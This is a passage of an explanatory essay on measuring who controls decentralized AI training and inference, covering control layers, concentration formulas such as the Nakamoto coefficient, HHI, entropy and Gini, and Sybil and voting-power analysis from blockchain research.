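# Measuring who controls decentralized AI training and inference

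## What is decentralized in AI, and what it means to control it

Decentralized AI is a loose name for ways of making, running and sharing AI systems in which no single company owns all the machines. People use it for three arrangements: strangers pool their computers over the internet to create a new model, they pool them to run an existing model, or a developer publishes a finished model that anyone can download and run alone. In all three, the hardware has many owners, but a few parties may still have power over the system because they supply the chips, maintain the code, control upgrades or pay the bills. Finding out whether they do takes some work.

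### Making, running and publishing a model

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A developer feeds the model huge amounts of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's output. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households. Inference is the use of the finished model, when a computer runs someone's question through the weights to produce an answer. Fine-tuning is a short second round of training that teaches a finished model a new subject or changes its behavior, at a small fraction of the cost of the original run.

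Decentralized training means training one model on machines that belong to several independent parties and communicate over the internet. Distributed training also uses machines in several places, but they may all belong to one company. Kryś and colleagues classify examples by the number of sites and the number of contributing parties. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across many sites, and many contributors at many sites trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights from the startup Prime Intellect. A large company with five data centres and a group of hobbyists can use much the same methods to reduce how often their machines need to exchange results, so the machines' locations are poor evidence of who controls the training.

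Their definition of decentralised training is stricter than the one above, since it also rules out any central coordinating entity. They concede that no training protocol had fully met it by July 2025. They still use INTELLECT-1 as their example, so the term is being applied to a run that falls short of the definition. A run can still have a centre if a single server merges everyone's results, or if an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors whether it does it. The coordinator is whoever or whatever admits machines to a run, assigns the work and merges the results.

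Decentralized inference spreads the running of a model over many owners' machines, sometimes by splitting a single request so that each machine does part of the calculation. Petals is one such network. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it, and it doesn't need a network. Both are called decentralized, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which rules regulators could enforce on inference, makes a distinction that people often miss: an inference network has an identity that someone could monitor, while a model on a home computer with no network supervisor does not.

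### Words from cryptocurrency

Many decentralized AI projects borrow technical mechanisms and vocabulary from cryptocurrencies. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on which entries come next. A token is a unit that the ledger tracks. People trade tokens, pay fees with them and, in some networks, vote with them.

The procedure has to tie influence to something scarce rather than give each account a vote, because anyone can open a thousand accounts on such a network for almost nothing. Proof of work uses computing power. Machines compete to solve a puzzle that has no other use, and the winner adds the next block of entries and collects new tokens. Proof of stake uses the tokens themselves, which holders lock up in return for voting weight and a share of the rewards.

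Small participants in proof-of-work and proof-of-stake systems wait a long time between rewards, so they form pools. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) explain in *SoK*, a survey of research on blockchain decentralization, that the leader of a proof-of-work mining pool decides what goes into the block. The members work on the puzzle, often without checking the block's contents, and the leader pays them in proportion to their computing power. A leader can therefore leave out transactions it dislikes without owning any of the hardware. Members of staking pools similarly hand their rights to a leader for a fee. If an attacker takes over a proof-of-work system, honest miners can buy more machines and outvote it. In a proof-of-stake system, however, an attacker with most of the stake can block the transfers that would dilute its share, and so stay in power indefinitely.

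In a proof-of-stake currency, a validator helps approve new blocks, often backed by other people's stake. In AI networks, the word usually means a participant that checks or scores the work of others, with its scores weighted by stake. Bittensor is the best-known case. According to *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026), its participants train models and earn TAO tokens in proportion to what those models contribute to the network. Whoever judges the value of those contributions has a good deal of power.

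The last term is the multi-signature key, which authorizes spending from a treasury or changes to a network's code only when enough of its holders sign. With a four-of-five key, any four holders can approve a change and any two can block one. If all five work for the same company, that company effectively controls the treasury or code.

### One thousand machines, one switch

Suppose 1,000 people each lend a computer to a training run, and one company operates the server that hands out the data and merges the results. The run continues if any one volunteer leaves, but it ends if the company turns off its server, even though the volunteers' computers still work and belong to them.

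Something close to this happened to SETI@home, which for two decades used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. In March 2020, when about 145,000 machines were active, the University of California, Berkeley, which handed out the work, announced that it would stop doing so at the end of the month. The SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* gives Berkeley's two reasons: the scientists had analysed all the data they needed for now, and managing the volunteers' processing took too much labour. Both reasons were sensible, and both concerned the coordinator's own needs. A smaller project of the same type, orbit@home, halted in 2013 because its grant money ran out.

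Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes architectural from political decentralization in an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Architectural decentralization is how many computers make up a system, and political decentralization is how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Even the second count can mislead, because tens of thousands of people in SETI@home controlled their own computers but could do nothing to keep the project going.

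What they lacked was effective control, the practical ability to do any of four things to a system, whatever its formal rules provide:

- direct it, by choosing the data, the tasks or which results earn a reward
- change it, by altering its code, its rules or the model's weights
- stop it
- exclude others from it, by refusing or removing a machine, a user or a customer

In practice, someone can have one kind of control without another. A cloud company can stop the machines it hosts even if it has no say in what they compute. Holders of an upgrade key may be able to rewrite the reward rules but unable to stop anyone from running an old copy of the software.

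US financial regulators recently had to define control for the same sort of system, because a token's legal status can depend on whether buyers rely on someone else's efforts for their profit. The SEC and CFTC's interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty to the "varying degrees of control" that people have over these systems. Its definition of a central party, quoted in the law firm McDermott's note *SEC issues interpretation on crypto asset regulation*, covers anyone with "operational, economic, or voting control". The blogger jemhs objects in *Regressive Decentralization?* that hardly any working network would count as decentralized under this definition, since a group holding a multi-signature key to the treasury would be enough to disqualify it. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask how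 much control each party has instead of looking for systems that no one controls.

Congress has tried other wordings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation*, the House version of the CLARITY Act would treat a blockchain as mature if no person, or group under common control, controls it and if it meets other conditions, including that certain owners hold less than 20% of the tokens. A Senate substitute, the Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, is closer to the four abilities. For one type of token distribution, it requires that nobody have "unilateral authority to alter, restrict, or direct" how the network issues tokens. Neither version is law. The bill failed a procedural vote in September (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026), and in mid-November Daodu was still asking whether it could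 pass before January (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

### Where control can sit

Someone may hold one of the four abilities at any of several points, or layers, in an AI system. Seven layers cover most cases.

| Layer | What a party holds there | What it can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design, manufacture and sale of processors | Exclude buyers; stop machines, if the chips contain a remote off-switch |
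| Hosting | Data centres and rented servers | Stop the machines it hosts; exclude customers |
| Software | The code that participants run | Change how every updated machine behaves |
| Coordination | Admission of machines, assignment of work, merging of results | Direct, stop, exclude |
| Weights | The trained model and its next version | All four before publication; none over copies afterwards |
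| Governance | Votes, upgrade keys, offices in a foundation | Change the rules; replace whoever holds the other layers |
| Funding | Grants, investment, a token treasury | Direct by choosing what to pay for; stop by ceasing to pay |

The layer-by-layer approach comes from the blockchain literature. Ovezik and colleagues use eight layers, including hardware, software, consensus and governance, and identify the resource at each layer and the parties that hold it. A blockchain fails their Minimum Decentralization Test if, at any layer, a single legal person holds enough of the resource to break a property that users care about, such as the ledger's ability to keep accepting new entries. The test is deliberately strict because a system with thousands of independent parties at every layer but one would look decentralized on average, even though the single party at the remaining layer could switch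 it off. Ovezik and colleagues also judge decentralization by who has actually joined, and give no credit for rules that merely allow anyone to join.

Independent owners can share a weak point without knowing it. Buterin gives several examples in the FEE essay: every computer on a network runs the same software and the software has a bug, one manufacturer builds most of the mining hardware and someone bribes or coerces it into adding a backdoor, or one exchange holds 70% of the coins at stake. A similar problem arises in federated learning, which lets hospitals, for example, train a shared model without pooling their patient records. Each owner keeps its own data, but the orchestration is usually centralized. Singh, Lu and colleagues object in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that this leaves a few entities in control of access and everyone else having to fit in with them.

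How much control a party has at some layer depends on how quickly the other participants could replace it. Buterin gives the example of an online community that meets on one company's forum, with the understanding that everyone will move if the owners misbehave. The owners can close the forum, but the community survives. A party becomes a chokepoint only when many participants depend on it and can't replace it quickly. Replacing a web forum might take a weekend, while replacing a supplier of advanced chips takes years.

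### Control and influence

Once a developer has published a model's weights and people have copied them, it can't recall, edit or switch off the copies, and it has none of the four abilities over them. It still decides whether to release another model, how capable that model will be, and what to leave out of its training data. Kryś and colleagues raise the possibility that the usual open-weight providers will stop publishing. If they did, existing models would keep working, but people who build by fine-tuning other people's models would have to rely on ageing ones, and few of them could afford to train a new one.

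That is influence, which differs from control in what happens to someone who refuses to go along. A user who ignores a developer's new release still has a working model, while a machine owner who ignores the coordinator's instructions is dropped from the run. Some cases are borderline. The maintainers of a popular program can't force anyone to install an update, but if nearly everyone installs updates automatically, there is little practical difference. Influence can also become control as the alternatives disappear.

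Publishing weights doesn't remove control at the other layers either. Kryś and colleagues argue that an open release falls well short of making the capability available at large scale, because serving a big model to many users still takes specialised hardware, usually in central clusters, at a price most people can't pay. A hosting company can refuse to host such a service, but it can't stop someone from running a small model on their own desktop. So who controls an open-weight model depends on its size and how heavily someone wants to use it.

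### Two opposite worries

Some people care about decentralized AI because they fear concentrated power. Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab observe that a few large organizations with centralized data and computers dominate AI, and they think it unreasonable for a small group of individuals to make the decisions about AI services for the rest of the world. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a training protocol as a direct way to address the computing bottleneck, on the argument that if ordinary consumer machines can each train a piece of a model, networks of small actors can build capable models too. Folding@home, a volunteer biology project, is a precedent for the scale. It gathered about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, though Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different workload and that the raw figure can't be applied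 to it directly. They also count about $145 million of venture capital in six startups in this field by mid-2025, so the projects that promise independence from big companies have investors too.

The other group fears a system in which nobody can intervene. If a model is dangerous or someone is misusing it, a government or the model's makers may want to shut it down, but a true peer-to-peer network might offer no obvious place to do it. Kryś and colleagues report that people within decentralized AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution. *Beyond Training* notes that a licence or court order binding in one country also loses much of its force when machines spread over many countries each hold only a fragment of the calculation.

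People who hope decentralized AI will prevent concentrated power and people who fear it will escape regulation both tend to take the word "decentralized" at face value, and both may be wrong about a given system. If a single company runs the coordinator, the volunteers don't have the independence they signed up for, and regulators have a company they can contact. If an anonymous group holds the upgrade keys, both groups have reason to worry, because power over the system is concentrated and regulators don't know whom to contact.

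## The formulas for concentration, and what each one misses

Measuring concentration at a layer starts with a list of who holds how much of the resource that matters there. Comparing that list with another network's, or with last year's, requires reducing it to a single number. Researchers mostly use five formulas for this, which can give very different results for the same list.

The examples for all the formulas use the same imaginary network, in which eight operators hold 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of the stake. Below, p₁ is the largest holder's share as a fraction (0.30), p₂ is the next largest, and so on down to pₙ, where n is the number of holders.

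### Five formulas

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares:

Cₖ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The top-k share is the combined share of the k largest operators. Here, the largest operator has 30% and the top three have 65%. The measure is easy to understand, but someone has to choose k, and the total doesn't show how that share is divided among them. Three operators with 63%, 1% and 1% would also have a top-three share of 65%.

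The Nakamoto coefficient fixes the share and counts the holders. Srinivasan and Lee (2017), in *Quantifying Decentralization*, named it after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator and defined it as the smallest number of entities that together reach 51% of a resource. For a general threshold t:

N(t) = the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ > t

When t is one half, the two largest operators hold exactly 50%, which isn't enough, so the coefficient is 3. The Bitcoin developer David Harding complained in a reply, *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, that English already had the word "majority" for this.

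The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) comes from the study of market competition. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

For the eight operators, the HHI is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 3 × 0.0025 = 0.18. Squaring gives big holders extra weight. The largest operator has 30% of the stake but contributes half of the index, while the three smallest have 15% of the stake and contribute about 4%. The lowest possible HHI for n holders is 1/n, when all their shares are equal, as Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*. The inverse, 1/HHI, is therefore the number of equal holders that would produce the same index, which here is about 5.6. Some studies square percentages instead of fractions and would report this HHI as 1,800.

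Shannon entropy comes from information theory. Multiply each share by its own base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits, and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out who owns a randomly chosen token. The eight operators have an entropy of about 2.71 bits, while eight equal operators would have 3. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, as Zhang, Ma and Liu do in *SoK: Blockchain Decentralization*, converts it to an equivalent number of equal holders, which is about 6.5 here.

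The Gini coefficient measures inequality. Take the difference between every pair of holders, average those differences and divide by twice the average share:

G = (sum of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n² × average share)

The sum includes each pair of operators in both orders and each operator paired with itself, so eight operators make 64 pairs. The average difference across those pairs is 8.75 percentage points and the average share is 12.5%, so the Gini is 8.75 / (2 × 12.5) = 0.35.

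### Ninety-two empty accounts

Suppose 92 people open empty accounts on this network. Nobody's power changes, so the three operators who could outvote the rest still can.

| List of holders | Nakamoto coefficient | HHI (equal holders) | Entropy, bits | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight operators | 3 | 0.18 (5.6) | 2.71 | 0.35 |
| The same eight and 92 empty accounts | 3 | 0.18 (5.6) | 2.71 | 0.95 |
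| One owner | 1 | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| One owner and 99 empty accounts | 1 | 1 (1) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 equal owners | 501 | 0.001 (1,000) | 9.97 | 0 |

The Gini rises from 0.35 to 0.95, and the other three measures don't change, since a share of zero adds nothing to any of their sums. In general, if empty accounts expand a list of n holders with a Gini of G to m holders, the new Gini is 1 − (n/m)(1 − G), which approaches 1 as m grows.

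The Gini depends heavily on who counts as a member, and an open network has no list of members. Srinivasan and Lee faced this problem when they measured the ownership of bitcoin. The Gini was above 0.99 when they counted everyone on Earth, because most people had none, and also when they counted every address with a balance, because so many held very little. They ended up counting only addresses with at least 185 bitcoins, worth about $500,000 at the time, so their result measured inequality only among large holders. They conceded that the cut-off was imperfect.

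The Gini is more misleading in the bottom rows of the table. A network with a single owner has a Gini of 0, the same as a network with a thousand equal owners, because a list with one name has no inequality. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, a comparison of the common measures, and conclude that people should use the Gini only when they care about inequality itself. Srinivasan and Lee had described a Gini of 1 as the case of one decision maker, which is right only if the list also includes many people who own nothing.

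Buterin (2021), in *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient*, raises a different objection, that the Gini mixes two problems. He imagines two societies. In the first, half the people share everything equally and the other half have nothing. In the second, one person has half of everything and everyone else shares the rest equally. With 1,000 people in each, the Gini is 0.5 in the first and 0.499 in the second, although only the second has a dominant owner. The HHI's equal-holder number separates them easily, at 500 for the first and about 4 for the second.

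He adds that a small balance on a ledger often doesn't mean its holder is poor. Someone with only $15 in the bank is in trouble, but someone with $15 in cryptocurrency probably opened a wallet once for fun. The same goes for a volunteer who lends a training run one old graphics card for a weekend. A high Gini may show only that a few members are much more interested than the others.

### When entropy looks too good

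Ju and colleagues recommend entropy as the general measure because it responds both to the number of participants and to how even their shares are, and it keeps growing as a network grows. They object that the HHI shrinks towards zero in large networks, which makes differences hard to see. This is a fair objection to the raw index, but taking the inverse mostly fixes the problem. For example, it converts indexes of 0.001 and 0.0005 into the equivalent of 1,000 and 2,000 equal holders, which are easier to tell apart.

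Entropy can overstate how widely control is shared. Buterin's second society has an entropy of about 5.98 bits, as much as 63 equal holders would have, while five equal partners have only 2.32 bits. By this measure, the society is far more decentralized than the partnership. But the overlord needs only one ally to form a majority, while three of the five partners must agree to form one. The 999 small owners raise the entropy but do little to check the overlord's power.

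Rényi entropy, which Ju and colleagues also discuss, shows where the disagreement comes from. It is a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, α, that sets how much the large holders count:

H_α = log₂(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α)

The eight operators are equivalent to 8 equal holders when α is 0 (a plain headcount), 6.5 as α approaches 1 (Shannon entropy), 5.6 when α is 2 (the inverse HHI) and 3.3 as α grows without limit (one divided by the largest share). These figures are fairly close together, but for the society with the overlord they are 1,000, 63, 4 and 2. A wide gap between the headcount and the other figures is a sign that a network has a few very large participants and many tiny ones, so it makes sense to publish more than one figure.

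### A third, a half or two thirds

Of the five formulas, only the Nakamoto coefficient takes account of what holders can do, and its value depends on which action is considered. The Ethereum project's guide, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, gives the thresholds for its own blockchain. Validators holding two thirds of the stake must agree before the network treats a block as final, so anyone with more than a third can prevent agreement by switching their machines off. In the eight-operator network, this would take two operators.

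An attacker with 34% of the stake could in theory get two contradictory versions of the ledger finalized at once by voting for both. If the honest validators split evenly, each version gets 34% plus half of the remaining 66%, or 67%, which is enough to finalize it. The attacker would need good control over which messages reach which validators, and would lose the whole stake as a penalty.

Above one half, which takes three of the eight operators, an attacker can outvote everyone else on which recent blocks to build on, and so can leave out other people's transactions or rearrange the latest entries. At two thirds, which takes four operators, the attacker can finalize whatever it likes and undo entries that everyone regarded as permanent. Bitcoin has no finalization step, and Harding notes that anyone with a majority of its mining power could in theory rewrite the ledger as far back as they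 wanted.

Stopping is easier than rewriting because a rule that requires broad agreement lets a small group block changes. If a change needs a share q of the votes, anyone who can withhold more than 1 − q can block it. Raising q therefore makes a system harder to capture but easier to paralyse. Ethereum partly remedies this by gradually draining the stake of absent validators when the network can't finalize, until they hold less than a third and the others can finalize without them.

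The coefficient also gives only the size of the smallest group with a majority. Among the eight operators, eight trios have a majority, and all of them include the largest operator. Without it, a majority takes four operators. The largest operator is therefore much harder to do without than the others, though a coefficient of 3 suggests three roughly comparable parties.

Harding's main criticism is that a miner with less than half the power can still reverse a recent payment if it is willing to spend money on the attempt, and the attempt gets cheaper as its share grows. If one miner has 30% and seventy have 1% each, the Nakamoto coefficient is 22. That looks much safer than the 3 in the example, but the largest miner is as big as the largest operator there. The top-1 share is the better guide to this kind of attack.

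Ju and colleagues warn that the coefficient assumes a coalition takes control once it reaches a certain share, which is true of voting on blocks but not of much else. A volunteer who supplied 60% of the machines for a company's training run could slow it badly by leaving, but would have no more say over the training data than any other volunteer.

To get a figure for a whole system, Srinivasan and Lee calculated the coefficient for each essential part and took the lowest. They chose this over comparing Ginis because the Gini can point to the wrong part. In their example, 1,000 exchanges have a Gini of 0.8 and ten miners have a Gini of 0.7, so the exchanges look like the weak spot. But an attacker would have to compromise 57 exchanges to control that part of the system, compared with only three miners to control mining. Taking the lowest coefficient follows the same logic as the Minimum Decentralization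 Test, and it also depends on which parts someone lists as essential. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge that if "founder and spokesman" counts as an essential part of Ethereum, the answer is automatically 1.

Each formula is useful for a different question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How few parties could stop, censor or rewrite a system that runs on votes? | Nakamoto coefficient, at the threshold for that act |
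| How much do the largest one, three or ten parties hold? | Top-k share |
| How concentrated is the resource, if large holders are the main concern? | HHI and its inverse |
| How widely is it spread, counting the small holders too? | Shannon entropy |
| How unequal are the members of a group whose membership is settled? | Gini coefficient |

The first three formulas matter most for measuring effective control. Entropy is good for tracking gradual change in one network. The Gini coefficient is hard to defend for any network that strangers can join for free, though newspaper readers probably know it best.

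### Time windows and cut-offs

All of this assumes that the list of shares is correct, and making the list takes considerable judgement. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (2025), a later survey by Ovezik and colleagues, broke the measurement process into steps, classified earlier studies by the choice each made at each step, and tested the alternatives on records of block production and token ownership from working blockchains. It found that someone could manipulate the result through these choices, for example by dropping wallets below some balance or by adding up blocks over a convenient period.

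The length of the measurement period matters because researchers can't observe mining power directly. They infer it from the blocks each miner produces, so a miner who produced x of the last n blocks presumably had about x/n of the power. A short period gives a noisy estimate, while a long one blurs real changes. Short periods can also miss small miners entirely. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, so a miner with 0.1% of the power will find no blocks on roughly 87% of days. Over a month, with some 4,320 blocks, the same miner has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

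Lin, Li and colleagues (2021) saw the effect in blocks from 2019, in *Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities*. Bitcoin's Gini was mostly between 0.45 and 0.60 when they calculated it by the day, and always higher by the month, reaching nearly 0.90. With the longer window, average entropy rose only from 3.81 to 4.09 bits, and the Nakamoto coefficient stayed at 4 or 5 for most of the year with either window. The big miners' shares had barely changed, but the longer window included many more tiny miners, who affect the Gini much as the 92 empty accounts do.

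Short windows can also make a network look more decentralized than it is. On 14 January 2019, Bitcoin's daily entropy rose to 6.2 bits and its Gini coefficient fell to 0.34. Lin and colleagues traced this to two of the day's 148 blocks, one with rewards going to more than 80 addresses and the other to more than 90. Their method had counted each address as a separate producer.

Cut-offs are at least as troublesome. Suppose an analyst studying the eight operators ignores anyone with under 10% of the stake and recalculates the shares of the remaining five. The Nakamoto coefficient falls from 3 to 2 and the HHI rises from 0.18 to 0.24, so the network looks more concentrated. But the Gini falls from 0.35 to about 0.24, so the network also looks more equal, and the analyst could support either conclusion by choosing which measure to report.

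A cut-off may still be right when a full list would include people who have no role in the process. Ovezik and colleagues give the example of Cosmos, a proof-of-stake network where only the top 180 validators help approve blocks, though many others hold stake. They advise applying any cut-off last, after grouping accounts by owner and estimating the shares.

*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) measured the concentration of ownership of UNI, the voting token of the Uniswap exchange, while varying which holders to count, which types of address to exclude, what period to cover, and whether to combine accounts with the same owner. Each version was defensible. On the 10,000-point scale, the HHI ranged from 109, equivalent to about 92 equal holders, to 2,336, equivalent to about 4.

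Across the same versions the Gini moved by less than 0.003, but UNI's Gini was already around 0.998. Hundreds of thousands of tiny holders put it so close to its ceiling that almost nothing that happens among the large holders can shift it. Its stability here therefore doesn't offset the weakness shown by the 92 empty accounts. Liu and colleagues want researchers to publish a range and state the choices behind it. That seems the least a reader should expect, since a single figure from this ledger could support either conclusion.

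### More participants, same concentration

People often treat the number of participants as a measure of decentralization in its own right. Ovezik and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis to test whether it is one. This statistical method looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why some measurements rise and fall together. If the number of participants and the concentration formulas all reflected the same property, one hidden variable would be enough to explain how they vary together.

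For block production, the method found one signal in proof-of-stake systems and two in proof-of-work systems, where the number of active participants varied separately from how evenly they shared power. One plausible reason is that small miners come and go, or have good and bad luck, without affecting the few large pools. Ju and colleagues found a related difference between blockchains that require permission to validate and those that anyone can join. The number of participants tracked entropy almost perfectly on the permissioned blockchains, but less well on Bitcoin and Ethereum, which are open to anyone.

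Both results describe the chains studied, and a new kind of network might behave differently. But they make it unsafe to assume, without checking each contributor's share, that a training run with 5,000 contributors is less concentrated than one with 500.

### Relationships between holders

Even a correct list of shares doesn't show how the holders depend on one another. *GPoS* (2025), a proposal to account for geography in proof-of-stake voting, compares a blockchain whose Nakamoto coefficient is 20 with another whose coefficient is 100. Despite its better score, the second could be stopped by a single power cut that hardly affects the first, if the second's validators all sit in one data centre and the first's are scattered around the world.

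*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) makes the general argument that shares and headcounts describe participants one at a time, while decentralization depends largely on who has to go through whom. Its main example is federated learning, where thousands of devices may each hold a small part of the data. Every formula above would score data ownership in such a system as highly decentralized, even though every device depends on one server. The paper proposes drawing the system as a network and stating which kind of centre one is looking for, such as a centre of ownership or of authority, before calling it centralized or not. This is more informative than a single index, but it requires knowing the connections, which public records seldom show.

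Buterin prefers the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient to the Gini, but accepts that they too ignore relationships between holders, even though the harm large holders can do depends on how easily they can collude. He defends the simple formulas as the best available while data on relationships is scarce. Harding doubts even the simple data. He points to three of the six things that Srinivasan and Lee measured: miners report their own names, exchanges report their own trading volumes, and anyone can create another Bitcoin address for free. Similarly, the eight operators in the example could be one company with eight accounts.

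## From accounts to the parties behind them

Suppose an investigator finds that one company owns three of the eight operators: those with 20% and 15% of the stake, and one of the two with 10%. No tokens have moved, but the list of holders now reads 45, 30, 10, 5, 5 and 5%.

| Measure | Eight accounts | Six owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto coefficient, more than a third | 2 | 1 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, more than half | 3 | 2 |
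| Nakamoto coefficient, more than two thirds | 4 | 2 |
| HHI (equal holders) | 0.18 (5.6) | 0.31 (3.2) |
| Entropy, bits | 2.71 | 2.02 |

Under Ethereum's rules, the company could stop the network from finalizing blocks without anyone's help, which had seemed to take two operators.

Combining accounts always lowers the entropy and raises the HHI, so figures based on accounts are a best case for decentralization. The exception is an account that holds many people's property. Ovezik and colleagues point out that an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. The customers own the tokens, but the exchange has the keys and can usually vote with the tokens, so the address counts as one holder when measuring control.

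It can also be unclear what counts as one party. Ovezik and colleagues compare a program maintained by a large organisation with one maintained by a handful of independent developers. More people work on the first, but a court order to a single legal entity could force changes to it.

### Why owners split their accounts

Sybil identities are false participants that one person creates. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network that anyone can join could have a reward system under which nobody gains by creating Sybil identities and power evens out over time.

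They measure effective power, the total resources of all the nodes (participating computers) that a person runs. The leader of a mining pool has the effective power of every machine in the pool, and the members have none. A network meets their standard if at least m people run nodes and

EP_max / EP_δ ≤ 1 + ε

where EP_max is the effective power of the largest participant and EP_δ is that of the participant at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralization means a large m, with ε and δ both zero, so that everyone has equal power. A reward system is certain to get there eventually if it meets four conditions:

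- at least m nodes make a profit
- people don't earn more by handing their resources to someone else's node
- nobody earns more by running several nodes than by running one
- the gap between the largest and smallest nodes closes over time

The model assumes that people do whatever pays best, reinvest some of what they earn, and earn it all from the network itself.

The conditions conflict. Wealth is already unequal, so the gap closes only if rewards favour small nodes. If rewards grow with the square root of a node's stake, someone with 100 tokens earns only ten times as much as someone with one token. But if she splits her tokens across 100 nodes, each earns as much as the small holder's node, so she earns 100 times as much in total. The network could discourage splitting by cutting the total reward as the number of nodes grows, but then small holders would earn more by merging their nodes,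 so they would end up in pools.

Kwon and colleagues prove that only rewards proportional to resources remove both temptations. Under proportional rewards, though, large and small holders grow at the same average rate, so only a long run of luck can close the gap between them. If the largest participant starts with 10,000 times the power of the smallest one counted, they estimate from simulations that the chance of ever reaching equality is at most about 1 in 100,000. Gaps of this size occur in practice. In one Bitcoin mining pool they examined, the largest miner had about 16,000 times the computing power of the median miner.

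A Sybil cost would resolve the conflict by making it more expensive for one person to run ten nodes than for ten people to run one each. A registration fee doesn't do this, because everyone pays the same fee per node. A trusted organisation that checks identities could impose such a cost, but then everyone depends on that organisation. Kwon and colleagues knew of no other method in 2019, and *Are blockchains decentralized?*, a 2022 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, didn't identify one either.

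Kwon and colleagues also found owners doing what the theory predicts. GXChain, a blockchain with 21 elected block producers, looked almost perfectly equal, with an entropy of 4.39 bits. Its public records showed that one account had created 16 of the producers and another the other five. If the creators still controlled them, the entropy was about 0.8 bits and the Nakamoto coefficient was 1 instead of 11. On another chain, Asch, 80 of the 87 active producers had similar names, had received the same start-up sum from a few shared addresses, and later sent money to a single address at almost the same time. This is strong circumstantial evidence of a common owner, but a careful owner could avoid leaving such evidence.

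### What the impossibility result leaves open

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Kwon and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have shown full decentralization to be improbable, not impossible. More importantly, they show only that near-equality is improbable, and few people need a network to be that equal. Imagine a network in which 20 holders have 4% of the power each and 200 holders have 0.1% each. Each large holder has 40 times the power of a small one, but it still takes at least 13 holders to form a majority. The proof gives no reason to think that such a network is unlikely, or that a single party will usually end up in charge.

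The model also leaves out people who participate for other reasons. Tor, which hides internet users' locations, and BitTorrent, which shares files, attract many participants without paying them, although neither requires a stake. Nano, a currency that pays no rewards for running a node, had 64 participants when Kwon and colleagues studied it. At least 37 had an outside motive, such as running a payments business that used the currency, and this group held about 80% of the power. Two participants still held about 45% between them, so outside motives don't guarantee that power is spread evenly.

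The theorem therefore does not cover volunteers who lend machines to an AI training run without pay, or runs whose coordinator checks who the contributors are. Such checks make it harder for one person to pose as fifty, but they also let the coordinator decide who may take part.

### What 30% of the votes is worth

The company's 45% changes the value of everyone else's stake too. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this by going through every possible coalition and counting those in which a given holder is decisive, meaning that the coalition has a majority with that holder and loses it without. For the six owners, under a rule of more than 50%, the counts are:

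| Stake | Coalitions in which the holder is decisive | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27 | 58.7% |
| 30% | 5 | 10.9% |
| 10% | 5 | 10.9% |
| 5% (each of three) | 3 | 6.5% |

The holder of 30% has no more power than the holder of 10%, because a majority can form in only two ways. The company can join with anyone who adds more than 5%, and either holder adds enough. Without the company, all five others have to vote together, so each of them is needed.

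If the eight operators were independent, the one with a 30% stake would have about 35% of the voting power. But one company owns three of the others, which reduces that operator's voting power to 11% even though its stake is unchanged. The company has 59% of the voting power, compared with the combined 42% its three accounts would have if they were separate parties.

Voting power depends on the voting rule as much as on the shares. If a decision needs more than two thirds of the vote, the counts become 17 for the company, 15 for the holder of 30% and 1 for each of the others. The holder of 30% now has nearly as much power as the company, because without that holder's support, the company can pass a decision only if everyone else votes with the company.

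*Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) applies a related index, the Shapley value, to ten proof-of-stake blockchains alongside the usual formulas. The Shapley value measures how often each holder's arrival creates the majority, across all the orders in which holders might join a coalition. Under the 50% rule, it gives the company 57% of the power and again ranks the holders of 30% and 10% equally.

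Both indexes treat holders as equally likely to side with anyone. This is reasonable for judging voting rules before anyone has used them, but after a few years of voting, holders have allies they are more likely to side with.

### Separate owners who vote together

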